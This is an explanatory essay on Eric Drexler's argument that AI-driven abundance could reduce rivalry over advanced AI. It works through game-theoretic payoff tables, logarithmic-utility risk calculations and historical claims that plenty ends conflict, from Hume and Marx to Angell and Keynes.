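# Would AI-driven abundance reduce conflict over advanced AI?

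## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Advanced artificial intelligence could make the world far richer, and governments and companies are competing to build it first. Researchers in AI strategy and governance study whether the prospect of that wealth would calm the competition. They draw on economics and game theory as much as on the study of war.

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, presented at a conference in London, Eric Drexler (2018) argued that AI-driven abundance could give rivals less reason to fight over advanced AI. Suppose that two powers are racing to develop it. Each fears what the other would do with a lead, and each is tempted to skimp on safety or sabotage its rival's work. If the technology would multiply usable resources by several hundred or a thousand, either power could become far richer than it is now with a modest fraction of the total. A secure share might then be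 worth nearly as much to each of them as the whole, and fighting over the rest would put that share at risk. Drexler uses "Paretotopian" to describe a reachable future in which almost everyone is much better off than now and almost no one is worse off.

### Gains and what they are worth

A situation is zero-sum when one side can gain only what the other loses. For example, if two laboratories divide a fixed stock of 100 chips and the first takes 60, the second gets 40. A situation is positive-sum when the total can grow. If the laboratories pool their orders and this lets the factory deliver 150 chips, both can have more than before.

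A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. If two laboratories start with 50 chips each and the total grows to 150, a split of 75 each is a Pareto improvement, but a split of 110 and 40 is not, because one laboratory loses 10 chips. Growth makes Pareto improvements possible but doesn't guarantee them, and the laboratories still have a zero-sum dispute over how to split the extra 50 chips.

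How bitter that quarrel becomes depends partly on diminishing marginal utility, the tendency for each additional unit of something to be worth less to its owner than the one before. A person's tenth coat, for example, is less useful than their first. Drexler uses a simple version, logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. His August 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which has the same title as the talk, gives the example that going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much value as going from $100 million to $200 million, though the second step involves a thousand times as much money. His case relies heavily on this assumption, because it implies that if resources grow a thousandfold, the difference in value between getting half of the total and getting nine-tenths is small compared with the gain from either share.

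### Two games and the security dilemma

Each side's best choice may depend on what the other side does, so its values alone are not enough to predict its behavior. Suppose two powers, A and B, each choose between racing and restraint, meaning slower and more careful development. The tables below show invented payoffs, with A's first and B's second in each cell.

The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

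| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Trust doesn't help, because A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will restrain.

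If the reward for racing against a restrained rival falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best to restrain if B restrains (3 against 2) and to race if B races (1 against 0). The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both restrain and one in which both race, and which one occurs depends on what each power expects the other to do. Suppose A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is better only if *p* is above one half. Two powers that would both prefer mutual restraint can therefore still end up racing solely because they doubt each other.

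A 2023 essay in Time describes a situation similar to this second game. A crowd stands on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob, someone else in the crowd, might be about to sprint, and that he himself could sprint more safely than Bob.

The two tables differ only in the reward for defecting against a rival who cooperates. Much of the disagreement about abundance is over whether it would lower that reward enough, relative to the reward for mutual restraint, to turn the first game into the second.

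Doubt also drives the security dilemma, in which what one side does to protect itself makes the other less safe. For example, if a country builds a missile shield, its neighbour may see the shield as preparation for an attack and build more missiles so that it can still retaliate. In the 2018 talk, Drexler described two parties each developing weapons that it considers defensive and the other considers aggressive, which leads to an arms race. This can happen even if neither party wants anything the other has, so greater wealth would not obviously remove the problem.

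### What Drexler means by AI services

Drexler expects enormous gains because of what he thinks advanced AI will be. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2018), a companion talk at the same conference, starts from what existing AI systems do, which is perform tasks for someone within bounded time and resources. He calls these tasks services. Earlier writers had often pictured a single artificial mind with its own goals instead. Drexler's favourite example of a service is translation. A system that translated a chemistry textbook superbly would need a lot of chemical knowledge, and perhaps some history, but it would only turn text in one language into text in another.

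*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) develops this into "comprehensive AI services", a range of services that expands toward covering every task, including developing new services. It argues that if advances in AI allow people to automate any human task step by step, they also allow people to automate AI research, because AI research consists of human tasks. Better AI then speeds up work on AI without any single system having to rewrite itself. In this picture, the products include agents, meaning systems that plan and act toward goals, such as self-driving cars.

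According to the report's preface, if Drexler is right, the problem of what AI systems might choose to do is relatively tractable, and attention shifts to what people will choose to do with them. The parties to any bargain are then rival governments and companies. This is a large assumption. In a later synthesis of his work, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler grants that systems which persistently pursued unbounded goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. But he holds that high capability does not require such goals and that developers can organise AI work without them.

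In the same synthesis, Drexler explains how services would lead to abundance. He uses "implementation capacity" to mean the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale, and he expects AI to speed up every stage. Models generate alternative designs, and developers test and revise them faster. Automation scales up production. Conversational interfaces make new systems easier to introduce, and continuous monitoring shows what needs changing. Faster work at one stage speeds up the next, and people can also use the added capacity to increase it further.

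In the May 2025 essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler expects software to change first and a great expansion of productive capacity to come later, because manufacturing systems are harder to develop than software or sensor networks. The physical part of the forecast is also the most speculative. In the 2018 talk, he considered energy on the scale of the solar system, about 10^26 watts, which is roughly five trillion times what humanity uses today. He called such possibilities realistic but not credible, because he thinks physics and engineering allow them but knows that officials will not plan around them. For talks with officials, he suggested more modest versions, such as very cheap solar power.

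The factor of a thousand is also an illustration, not a result Drexler derives from a model of the economy. For comparison, he cites typical world growth of about 3.5% a year, and at that rate a thousandfold rise takes some 200 years. The speed would be new, because the rise would come within the period for which present leaders make decisions.

### How the argument developed

Drexler wrote the material on AI services between December 2016 and November 2018 in a series of documents he shared online, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. He was then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which published the 2019 report. *About the Author* lists his current post as Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, where he works on the geopolitical implications of advanced AI. The report is mainly about the nature and safety of AI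 systems. He made the argument about resources and conflict in the 2018 talk, at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited means.

He returned to the subject in 2024 in a newsletter, *AI Prospects*. In July he wrote about structured transparency, his term for arrangements that reveal agreed facts, such as the absence of attack forces, while keeping other information secret. On 13 August he published the fuller written version of the resource argument. In December he urged governments to prepare for a late change of military strategy, and in May 2025 he argued that no power can be confident of winning an AI race. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* then collected twenty-seven articles from two years.

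Drexler came to rely less on abundance over time. In the talk, his argument rests mostly on abundance, and he gives defensive weapons a few sentences. In the later synthesis, he treats abundance as addressing only the motive for conflict, and argues that security separately requires verification and defences that can withstand attack.

### The rivalry in late 2026

The United States and China are at the centre of this debate, and the United States leads. From 2023 to late 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier of its capability index was American, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, as Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That headline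 was premature, because Kimi K3 did worse when the British and American government testing institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), set it a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Later estimates disagree about whether the gap is closing. China Daily, a state newspaper, put the difference in performance at a record low of about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months. American policy can affect the gap, since Moonshot expects its six-month interval between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*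 (2026). The American lead is only months long, and research itself is speeding up. In September OpenAI reported that AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, which also covers that scientist's call for a slower pace.

### Where the views part

Drexler's argument builds on old claims that plenty or trade would end war. Its opponents mostly accept that AI could bring great wealth, but doubt that rivals fight over wealth. One school of international relations holds that states seek power relative to other states, which growth cannot increase for everyone. Other scholars trace wars to the fear of decline, since a state that expects to weaken can think it safer to attack now. Drexler responds to them with proposals for defensive stability. Status,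 sacred values and the wish to dominate are further motives that money may not satisfy.

These positions rest on narrower disputes that mathematics or evidence can help resolve. The first is over how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer, and whether it falls for governments as it does for individuals. Formal models of AI races bear on whether larger gains make rivals more cooperative or more reckless, and the historical record bears on whether prosperity has reduced war. Even parties that want a bargain must agree on how to divide the gains and what baseline to measure them against. The party that falls behind also needs some assurance that the leader will still share the gains once it is strong enough to refuse. Companies do much of the racing, and they may not behave as states do. Finally, the prospect of abundance can change decisions only if decision-makers come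 to believe in it before the race is over.

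## Drexler's argument from expanding resources

Drexler compares three situations that differ only in the total resources to divide. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he drew them as diagrams, with one party's resources on each axis and a line showing every possible division of the total. In the numbers below, two actors, A and B, start with half a unit each.

### From a fixed total to a thousandfold rise

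If A and B each hold half of a fixed total of 1 unit, A can gain only at B's expense. If A takes 0.9, B has 0.1 left. A is better off, but under logarithmic utility B loses far more value than A gains, because B's holdings fall to a fifth of what they were while A's less than double.

Now suppose the total grows by 50%, to 1.5 units. In the 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler calls this a moderate expansion, though large by the standards of short-term economic growth. Any split that gives each actor more than a third of the total leaves both better off than before. If A takes all the growth but none of B's original holding, A has 1 and B still has 0.5. But a greedy actor can still do great harm. If A takes 90% of the total, A has 1.35 and B has 0.15, so A has seized the growth and most of what B already owned.

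With a thousandfold rise there are 1,000 units. If A takes all the growth, it has 999.5 and B still has 0.5. If A takes 90% of the total, it has 900 and B has 100, two hundred times what B started with. In the talk, Drexler points out that these two outcomes have switched position on the diagram. At 1.5 units, B does worse when A takes 90% of the total than when A takes all the growth, but at 1,000 units B does much better. The switch comes at 5 units, where B's 10% equals the 0.5 it began with. Above that, even a 90/10 split is a Pareto improvement, leaving both A and B with more than they started with.

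Drexler draws the thousandfold case on a logarithmic scale, so that distances on the page represent value. "Paretotopia" is his name for the part of the diagram where both parties make very large gains. This region excludes splits in which one party takes nearly everything, but it includes a wide range of other unequal splits.

### How much risk is a larger share worth?

So far, the argument shows only that B need not lose. Drexler relies on logarithmic utility to explain why A would settle for half when it might get 900 units.

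If value is measured by the natural logarithm (ln) of resources, each doubling of resources adds about 0.69. Half of a total *Q* is then worth ln(0.5*Q*), and nine-tenths is worth ln(0.9*Q*). The difference is ln(0.9*Q* / 0.5*Q*), or ln(1.8), which is about 0.59. Because *Q* cancels out, A gains as much value by moving from 50% to 90% of 1,000 units as from 50% to 90% of 1.5 units.

In the model, taking 90% instead of an equal share gives A an extra 0.59 in utility whatever the total, while the value of an equal share grows with the total. Compared with its starting point, A gains 0.41 from an equal split of 1.5 units and 6.91 from an equal split of 1,000. The extra 0.59 is larger than the whole gain from sharing in the first case and about a twelfth of it in the second. Drexler's wording sometimes obscures this. In a footnote to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that under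 logarithmic utility and greatly expanded gains, the marginal utility of capturing a greater share diminishes, but in the model it diminishes only relative to the gain from sharing.

This affects how much risk A should accept. Suppose A can have half of the total for sure, or try to seize 90% and fail with probability *p*, and suppose that failure puts A back at 0.5. Trying is better only if

(1 − *p*) × ln(0.9*Q*) + *p* × ln(0.5) > ln(0.5*Q*).

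Subtracting ln(0.5) from both sides gives

(1 − *p*) × ln(1.8*Q*) > ln(*Q*),

and solving for *p* gives

*p* < ln(1.8) / ln(1.8*Q*).

The right-hand side is the tolerable failure risk, the highest chance of failure at which trying to seize the larger share is still better than accepting the smaller share for certain. It falls from about 59% (0.59 / 0.99) at 1.5 units to about 8% (0.59 / 7.50) at 1,000 units.

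| Total | Equal share | 90% share | Value gained from equal share | Extra value of 90% share | Tolerable failure risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 2.30 | 0.59 | 20% |
| 100 | 50 | 90 | 4.61 | 0.59 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 900 | 6.91 | 0.59 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 900,000 | 13.82 | 0.59 | 4% |

Most of the fall in the risk A would tolerate comes early. A tenfold rise in resources already brings it down to 20%, and going from a thousandfold to a millionfold only halves it. So the argument would work nearly as well with a factor of a few hundred as with Drexler's illustrative thousand. It depends more on the shape of the utility curve. If value rose in direct proportion to resources, A would still tolerate a 44% risk at 1,000 units.

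In the talk, Drexler says that after accounting for risk, the gains from trying to grab everything are negative. The calculation supports him only if the attempt's chance of failure is above the threshold, which is about 9% for a bid to take all the growth and leave B with its original 0.5.

### What happens when the attempt fails

The 8% figure assumes that A loses the whole expansion if its attempt fails. Suppose instead that abundance arrives whoever wins, and that if A fails, B takes 90% and A gets 10%. A then stands to gain ln(1.8), or 0.59, and to lose ln(5), or 1.61. Its tolerable failure risk is 0.59 / (0.59 + 1.61), or about 27%, for any total, whether 1.5 units or 1,000. In this version, abundance discourages A only to the extent that a struggle would endanger the abundance itself.

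*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid AI progress would raise, includes a similar condition. It restates the argument for rivalry between the United States and China and concludes that cooperation would be more rational "in cases where cooperation leads to abundance". In those cases the argument hardly needs a theory of utility. If cooperation leads to 1,000 units and conflict keeps the total at 1, a country that gets a tenth of the total through cooperation has 100 times as much as one that gets everything through conflict. The argument then depends on the claim that conflict would prevent the expansion, which is more plausible for a war that destroys chip factories than for a commercial race that one side wins.

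War could also leave A worse off than it is today, and Drexler mentions global destruction as a possible cost. In the model, moderate destruction changes less than one might expect. Suppose failure leaves A with a tenth of its original holdings, or 0.05. The tolerable risk at 1.5 units falls from 59% to 18%, but at 1,000 units it falls only from 8% to 6%. After a thousandfold rise, A is deterred mostly by the growth it would forgo. (For complete annihilation the logarithm gives no usable answer, because the value of zero resources is minus infinity and no chance of it would ever be acceptable.)

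Another assumption is that A is certain to receive the half share. Suppose instead that A thinks a deal with B has a 20% chance of collapsing and returning A to 0.5. A would then accept a 26% chance of failure in going for the larger share. Because A has so much to gain either way, its choice depends almost entirely on which course is more likely to deliver the growth at all. An actor that distrusts its rival enough could by the same reasoning decide to race.

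### Why greed might fail

Drexler thinks attempts at unilateral gain provoke opposition, which makes them more likely to fail, while proposals that look reasonably fair attract support. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he also gives reasons to doubt that any state could be confident of winning.

One reason is that states know little about what their rivals have. Drexler cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. New algorithms can also invalidate a forecast based on who has the most computing power. An advantage in the laboratory may not hold in a conflict, since systems that do well in controlled settings often fail badly against someone trying to defeat them. Finally, a state that believes it is losing could resort to extreme measures. One possibility he describes is a high-altitude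 nuclear explosion, which would destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres around without directly killing anyone.

If Drexler is right about this, the threshold is hard to meet at 1,000 units. A would need to be more than 92% sure of success, compared with only 41% at 1.5 units. Few governments could honestly claim that much confidence about a contest fought with weapons that don't exist yet.

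Drexler's claim that greed provokes opposition is weaker, because abundance also gives B less reason to resist. Suppose A demands 900 of the 1,000 units. B can accept 100, or fight for an equal share and risk falling back to 0.5. By the same calculation, B should fight only if its chance of failure is below about 23%. With 1.5 units in total, B has no reason to accept the same 90% demand, because accepting would leave it with 0.15 and even a failed fight, on these assumptions, would leave it with 0.5. At 1,000 units, B is still willing to run a larger risk for fairness than A is for greed (23% against 8%), which favours Drexler. But a bold A might expect B to give in. B's resistance is probably a reliable deterrent only if B cares about something besides its own resources, such as being treated fairly or what A might do with 900 units.

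### One large decision or many small ones

In a footnote to the essay, Drexler admits that the logarithmic curve doesn't fully capture his point. On that curve, doubling $100,000 adds as much value as doubling $100 million. But he thinks most people who now receive $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that income than about whether a life-changing windfall came to $100 million or $200 million a year.

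Drexler concludes that how much people value an outcome depends on their starting point. Someone starting with 0.5 units may hardly care about the difference between 500 and 900. This is a stronger claim than the one in the calculation above, where the gap between the two shares stays at 0.59 and only its relative size shrinks. If the gap itself shrinks, the tolerable failure risk is below 8%. But Drexler offers the example as intuition and doesn't propose another curve to quantify the effect.

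Drexler says this dependence on viewpoint applies only when decision-makers face what is "in effect a single-step decision" about a large expansion, rather than a series of incremental decisions. In a series, someone already used to $100 million a year might want the next $100 million quite badly.

The condition also matters for the logarithmic version. Suppose abundance arrives in yearly steps. Each year A and B start with equal holdings, the total grows, and A decides whether to take half of the new total or try for 90%. If A loses only that year's growth when an attempt fails, the same formula applies, but *Q* is now the factor by which the total grows in one year.

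| Pace of growth | Time to a thousandfold rise | Tolerable failure risk each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% a year | about 200 years | 94% |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | about 25 years | 68% |
| Doubling every year | about 10 years | 46% |
| Doubling every six months | about 5 years | 30% |
| All at once | one step | 8% |

The two intermediate paces, 2.5 years and six months, come from rough calculations in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In the first, automated factories build more automated factories, doubling their number about every 2.5 years. In the second, a robot does the work of several employees and earns back its cost in less than six months. Even at the faster pace, an actor that looks only one year ahead would tolerate nearly four times as much risk as one facing the whole rise at once. Growth that is very fast by economic standards can therefore still be too slow for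 Drexler's argument if leaders decide year by year.

Looking further ahead would make A more cautious only if a failed attempt would do lasting damage. If a war in the first year ended growth for good, A would stand to lose the entire thousandfold rise, and its tolerable risk would fall back to 8%. This restraint would weaken as the growth came in. With only one doubling left, A's tolerable risk would return to 46%, assuming it could keep what it already had. A and B would therefore have the strongest incentives to reach an agreement early, but their incentives to break it would grow over time.

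Drexler's condition can therefore hold even if factories take decades to build, so long as leaders settle the whole path in one choice and understand the stakes when they make it. But governments constantly revise their policies. A treaty signed before the expansion would look like a single decision at first, but governments would then have to decide each year whether to comply.

Taking many small steps has the advantage that each side can test the other's good faith with little at stake and stop cooperating if it cheats. But Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found that rivals can behave worse when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, though people often conclude the opposite. In their model of conflict over several periods, waste increases with the potential growth rate of resources and with how much the parties value the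 future.

A longer future can make fighting more attractive when winning now improves a party's later position. In an invented example, two rivals share 10 units of income a year. If they settle, each gets 5 but spends 2 on arms to stop the other from cheating, which leaves 3. If they fight, both lose this year's income, but the winner then gets all 10 units every year and no longer needs to arm. With an even chance of winning, fighting brings each rival an average of 5 units in each later year. If there is only one later year, settling brings each rival 6 units in total and fighting brings an average of 5. If there are two, settling brings 9 and fighting brings an average of 10.

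This example counts average resources and ignores diminishing marginal utility, which would give more weight to the loser's fate. Still, some evidence shows that people respond to such incentives. The working paper *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2009) covers disputes in which fighting and settling lead to very different strategic positions, and reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects were more likely to choose risky conflict as the future became more important. A laboratory game differs greatly from a contest between nuclear powers, but AI development resembles these models in at least one respect, since a party that gains a larger share of computing power this year can use it to get further ahead next year. The yearly version of the problem may therefore be worse than the table suggests, because the table leaves out any such advantage.

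### Needs that run out and goods that need no dividing

Drexler has other reasons to expect less conflict over resources. One is that people can fully satisfy some desires, so the value of extra resources for satisfying them drops faster than a logarithmic curve implies. For example, once everyone in a country has good medical care, another hospital adds little.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) calculate in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that guaranteeing everyone on Earth $40,000 a year would take 5% of world output if output were 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, and less than 0.4% after a thousandfold rise. They suggest that if a state became rich enough, it might not matter much whether it gave the rest of the world 0.1% or 10% of its output, as long as it gave something. This extends Drexler's point from rivals to bystanders, who have no power to bargain for a share but could do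 very well out of a tiny one. However, their reasoning covers only aims that compete for resources. Extra wealth wouldn't satisfy both of two groups that want incompatible things for the same holy site.

Bostrom and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about who will build advanced AI makes sharing attractive as a form of insurance. Under logarithmic utility, a sure 300 units is worth as much as a coin toss between 900 and 100, even though the toss yields 500 on average. An actor that sees its chances as even should therefore be willing to accept much less than the average outcome to avoid the gamble. This motive fades once it becomes clear who is ahead. They think most people also value each additional amount of power less, since most would rather have certain control over their own life than a 10% chance of control over ten lives and a 90% chance of control over none. That seems true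 of most people, but those who end up running governments and AI companies may be less typical.

Another supporting factor Drexler cites is the growing importance of information goods, which many people can use at once. If A designs a better vaccine or solar cell, B can use the design without leaving A with less of it, whereas they have to divide land and energy. However, A can keep a design secret to preserve a military or commercial lead.

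### The limits Drexler concedes

Drexler presents the model as describing one part of a complex reality. He grants that abundance would only partly ease competition for status and that the desire for power over others would remain a problem. He addresses security with separate arguments about defensive stability. He also leaves aside the upheaval he expects from any great advance in technology, because he thinks some such upheaval is coming whether or not people would prefer the past.

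Drexler makes his largest concession in a footnote about the origins of war. He traces war back to tribes fighting over land and the food it could provide, and thinks competition for resources still underlies many later conflicts. But he says religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear have since become causes of war in their own right. Even if competition for resources vanished, he writes, its effects "would persist indefinitely".

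## Earlier versions of the claim that plenty ends conflict

Philosophers and economists have argued since at least the eighteenth century that people quarrel because there is too little to go round. They have disagreed about how plenty would change this, and some of the objections to their arguments also apply to Drexler's.

### Goods without limit

In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines a world in which nature gives everyone all they could want without work. He argues that nobody there would have thought of justice, by which he mainly means rules about property and promises. If someone took an object, its owner could pick up another just as good. He argues that extreme want also makes the rules useless, since nobody blames the survivors of a shipwreck for grabbing whatever might save them.

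Hume thinks plenty explains why people use air and water freely and nobody owns them. But where water is scarce and land is plentiful, people may claim the water and leave the land in common. Ships can sail the oceans without using them up, but states have still claimed exclusive control of them because the profits from navigation are limited. These cases suggest that when one good becomes abundant, disputes can move to whatever is still scarce.

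Hume points out that when poets described a golden age, they gave it rivers of wine and milk but also removed avarice, ambition and cruelty from human nature. He therefore doesn't show that people with plenty would live in peace.

The American philosopher John Rawls kept much of Hume's account but put more weight on conflict between people's beliefs. Tebble (2016), in *On the Circumstances of Justice*, quotes him as allowing that people might largely overcome scarcity while "deep and pervasive differences of religious, philosophical, and ethical doctrine remain". Kindness wouldn't remove these differences, since the ideals of saints can clash as badly as any other interests. Tebble gives the example of a land of plenty in which one group's beliefs require it to build a place of worship. A second group's beliefs require a different one and rule out the first, and a third group wants to forbid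 all such buildings, so more building materials wouldn't satisfy all three.

Rawls's point refutes the idea that a rich enough world could do without rules. It is a weaker objection to Drexler's argument, because people can disagree about places of worship without going to war over them, and removing one motive for war could still make war rarer.

Another passage in Hume is more troubling for Drexler. Hume imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak to resist them. He thinks humans should treat these creatures gently but wouldn't be bound by rules of justice toward them, so the creatures would keep their possessions only as long as humans let them. A country that fell far enough behind in AI could be in a similar position. Even a small share of a vastly larger total might make it rich, but it would keep that share only as long as the leading country allowed it.

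### The end of the struggle for necessities

Karl Marx saw abundance as a practical condition for a classless society. In *The German Ideology*, which he wrote with Friedrich Engels in the 1840s, he argued that communism could not last without highly developed production, because people with too little to share would all be in want and would go back to fighting over necessities.

Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875) described two stages. At first, workers would receive certificates for the hours they worked and exchange them for goods that took the same amount of labour to make. A stronger worker would still earn more, and a worker with fewer children would still live better on the same pay. Society could give to each according to their needs only later, once people wanted to work and wealth was more abundant.

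The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen made the best-known criticism in his lecture *Equality*. Cohen thought Marx's pessimism about people was why he needed to be so optimistic about technology. Marx believed that anything short of complete abundance would guarantee continued strife, so a decent society depended on achieving it. Cohen didn't expect complete abundance, because he thought the Earth's resources would limit production however much technical knowledge grew. He concluded that socialists had to work out what a fair distribution would be under scarcity, a question Marx had largely put aside.

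Cohen was less sure that people could never find new ways to supply the goods they wanted, and AI-driven manufacturing might be one. But his criticism of Marx's reasoning doesn't depend on whether they do, because a theory that requires limitless abundance fails if abundance is only very large. Drexler's model doesn't have this weakness, since most of the effect comes with the first tenfold rise.

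In the 1960s, some American writers thought technology had brought abundance within reach. The designer Buckminster Fuller thought wars came from the belief that there could never be enough for everyone. He considered this belief out of date because engineers were learning to do more and more with less material. He proposed a World Game as an alternative to military war games. Its players would look for ways to meet everyone's needs without putting anyone at a disadvantage, which is close to a Pareto improvement. But knowing how to supply everyone doesn't mean anyone will do it. Farmers already grow enough food for the world's population, and hunger persists, often because of war.

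The anarchist Murray Bookchin expected more of a struggle. In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, he argued that scarcity had provided the rationale for the patriarchal family, private property, class rule and the state. Once technology could end want, that rationale would be gone, but people would still have to overthrow these institutions. In the title essay, Bookchin (1968) traced every social conflict in the United States at the time to a demand that people be able to realise their full potential. If he was right, the prospect of plenty can make conflict worse for a while, because people at the bottom of a hierarchy can see that the hierarchy is no longer necessary.

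### Growth instead of redistribution

After the Second World War, American officials tried a more modest version of the idea. *The politics of productivity* (Maier, 1977) traces their plans for the world economy to how the United States had handled its own economic conflicts before and during the New Deal, President Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s. Business leaders and reformers had never settled their dispute over economic power, but they could agree on producing more. The officials took the same approach abroad and tried to turn class conflicts into problems of output.

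The economist Lekachman (1976) wrote in the magazine Partisan Review that nearly everyone had got something out of each year's growth and class conflict had softened. Radical unions and socialist parties in Europe and Japan dropped or toned down their plans for redistributive taxes, nationalisation and confiscatory inheritance taxes. In the United States, polls suggested that the presidential candidate George McGovern had lost votes among factory workers and their wives by proposing redistribution. But Lekachman noted that black Americans and Puerto Ricans had largely missed out on the gains.

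Cohen similarly wrote that calls for equality can seem shrill while the worse off are steadily getting richer, even if the gap between rich and poor is growing. If average living standards had to fall, he argued, the poor could no longer settle for improvement instead of equality, and large gaps would become harder to defend.

The postwar decades are the closest these older versions come to a practical test, and they give Drexler some support. Growth far short of a thousandfold seems to have made people less inclined to fight over shares. It also came in yearly steps, which his argument accounts for poorly. But welfare states and the fear of communism may partly explain the change. Unions and employers could also rely on courts and governments to enforce their agreements, whereas rival great powers have no government above them.

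### Conquest that does not pay

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that states could not enrich themselves through conquest. Modern wealth depends on credit and contracts, he held, so a conqueror who confiscated it would destroy much of its value and damage his own economy too. If he respected the inhabitants' property instead, they would keep the wealth and he would gain nothing. This argument doesn't require the world to become richer. Angell wrote that when Germany annexed Alsace from France in 1871, no individual German acquired any Alsatian property. Weak states also did well. Norway had more merchant shipping for its population than Britain, and Belgian government bonds sold at higher prices than comparable German ones.

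In game theory terms, Angell argued that the reward for attacking a peaceful neighbour was already low. Drexler hopes abundance will lower that reward, at least relative to the gains from cooperation.

Angell thought war was irrational, but that naive and common beliefs about power drove states towards it, as Alex de Waal explains in the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On*. *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion* (Wyne, 2014) quotes a letter of March 1913 in which Angell called war between Britain and Germany "extremely likely". Many people nevertheless remember him as the man who declared war impossible just before the First World War. Angell may have been partly to blame for this, since Wyne also cites a report that he announced in 1914 that European powers would never fight each other again.

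The correct reading of Angell weakens Drexler's case more than the popular one does. Angell may have been largely right that nobody would profit from war, and the war happened anyway. If he had predicted peace because war didn't pay, the obvious lesson would be that his forecast was bad. In 1910 Sir Edward Grey, who was British foreign secretary both then and when Britain entered the war in 1914, remarked that Angell's thesis might be true but would not affect how nations behaved until they were convinced of it.

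### Peace as an assumption

The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever others have, and relative ones, which they feel only if satisfying them makes them superior to others. He thought growth might soon satisfy the absolute needs, but that the relative ones might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living. Marx and Engels had raised a further difficulty in *The German Ideology*, writing that satisfying one need leads people to develop new ones.

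Keynes thought some people would keep blindly pursuing wealth after they had enough, though others would stop admiring them for it. He assumed in his forecast that there would be no important wars, and he listed the determination to avoid them among the things that would govern how fast abundance came, but he didn't argue that abundance would bring peace.

The Second World War began nine years later, and living standards in Britain and the United States still rose by roughly as much as he had predicted. This weakens Drexler's case, which is strongest if conflict would prevent abundance. A war between nuclear powers could do much more lasting damage, but a sabotage campaign or a limited war might only delay the gains.

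Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) also takes peace largely for granted. He supposes that people have developed superintelligence safely and governed it well, and asks what would give their lives purpose once machines could do everything for them. The book is therefore more about how to live with abundance than about how rivals could reach it without fighting.

Leaders of AI companies now regularly promise abundance. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that intelligence and energy would become extremely abundant in the 2030s. Elon Musk told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that robots would outnumber people and satisfy all human needs. Both were talking mainly about living standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came closer to Drexler's argument in a 2025 interview with Wired by suggesting that abundance could make people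 think in less zero-sum terms. For example, nearly free energy would make it cheap to remove salt from seawater, so people would have less reason to compete for fresh water.

These leaders have a commercial interest in making such promises. They are also racing one another to build the technology, so expecting abundance evidently isn't enough to make people slow down.

### Expecting abundance

Drexler wrote about abundance for decades before he connected it with AI services. *Engines of Creation* (1986) predicted that tiny machines would build products molecule by molecule. In it, he also warned that the first state to develop these machines could quickly build a decisive military force. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), he described a later version of the technology, which would make high-quality goods cheaply from common materials.

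Drexler's argument about AI differs from most of the older ones in its timing. In Hume's imaginary world and Marx's higher phase of communism, people behave differently because they already have plenty. Drexler wants rivals to change course before they have it, because of what they expect to gain, while they can still choose between an agreement and a race. Like Angell, he therefore depends on persuading leaders in advance, and he has to persuade them about a future they can't yet observe.

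He also claims less than Marx or Bookchin, because his argument requires only that rivals have less reason to fight. They could still dislike each other and argue over shares.

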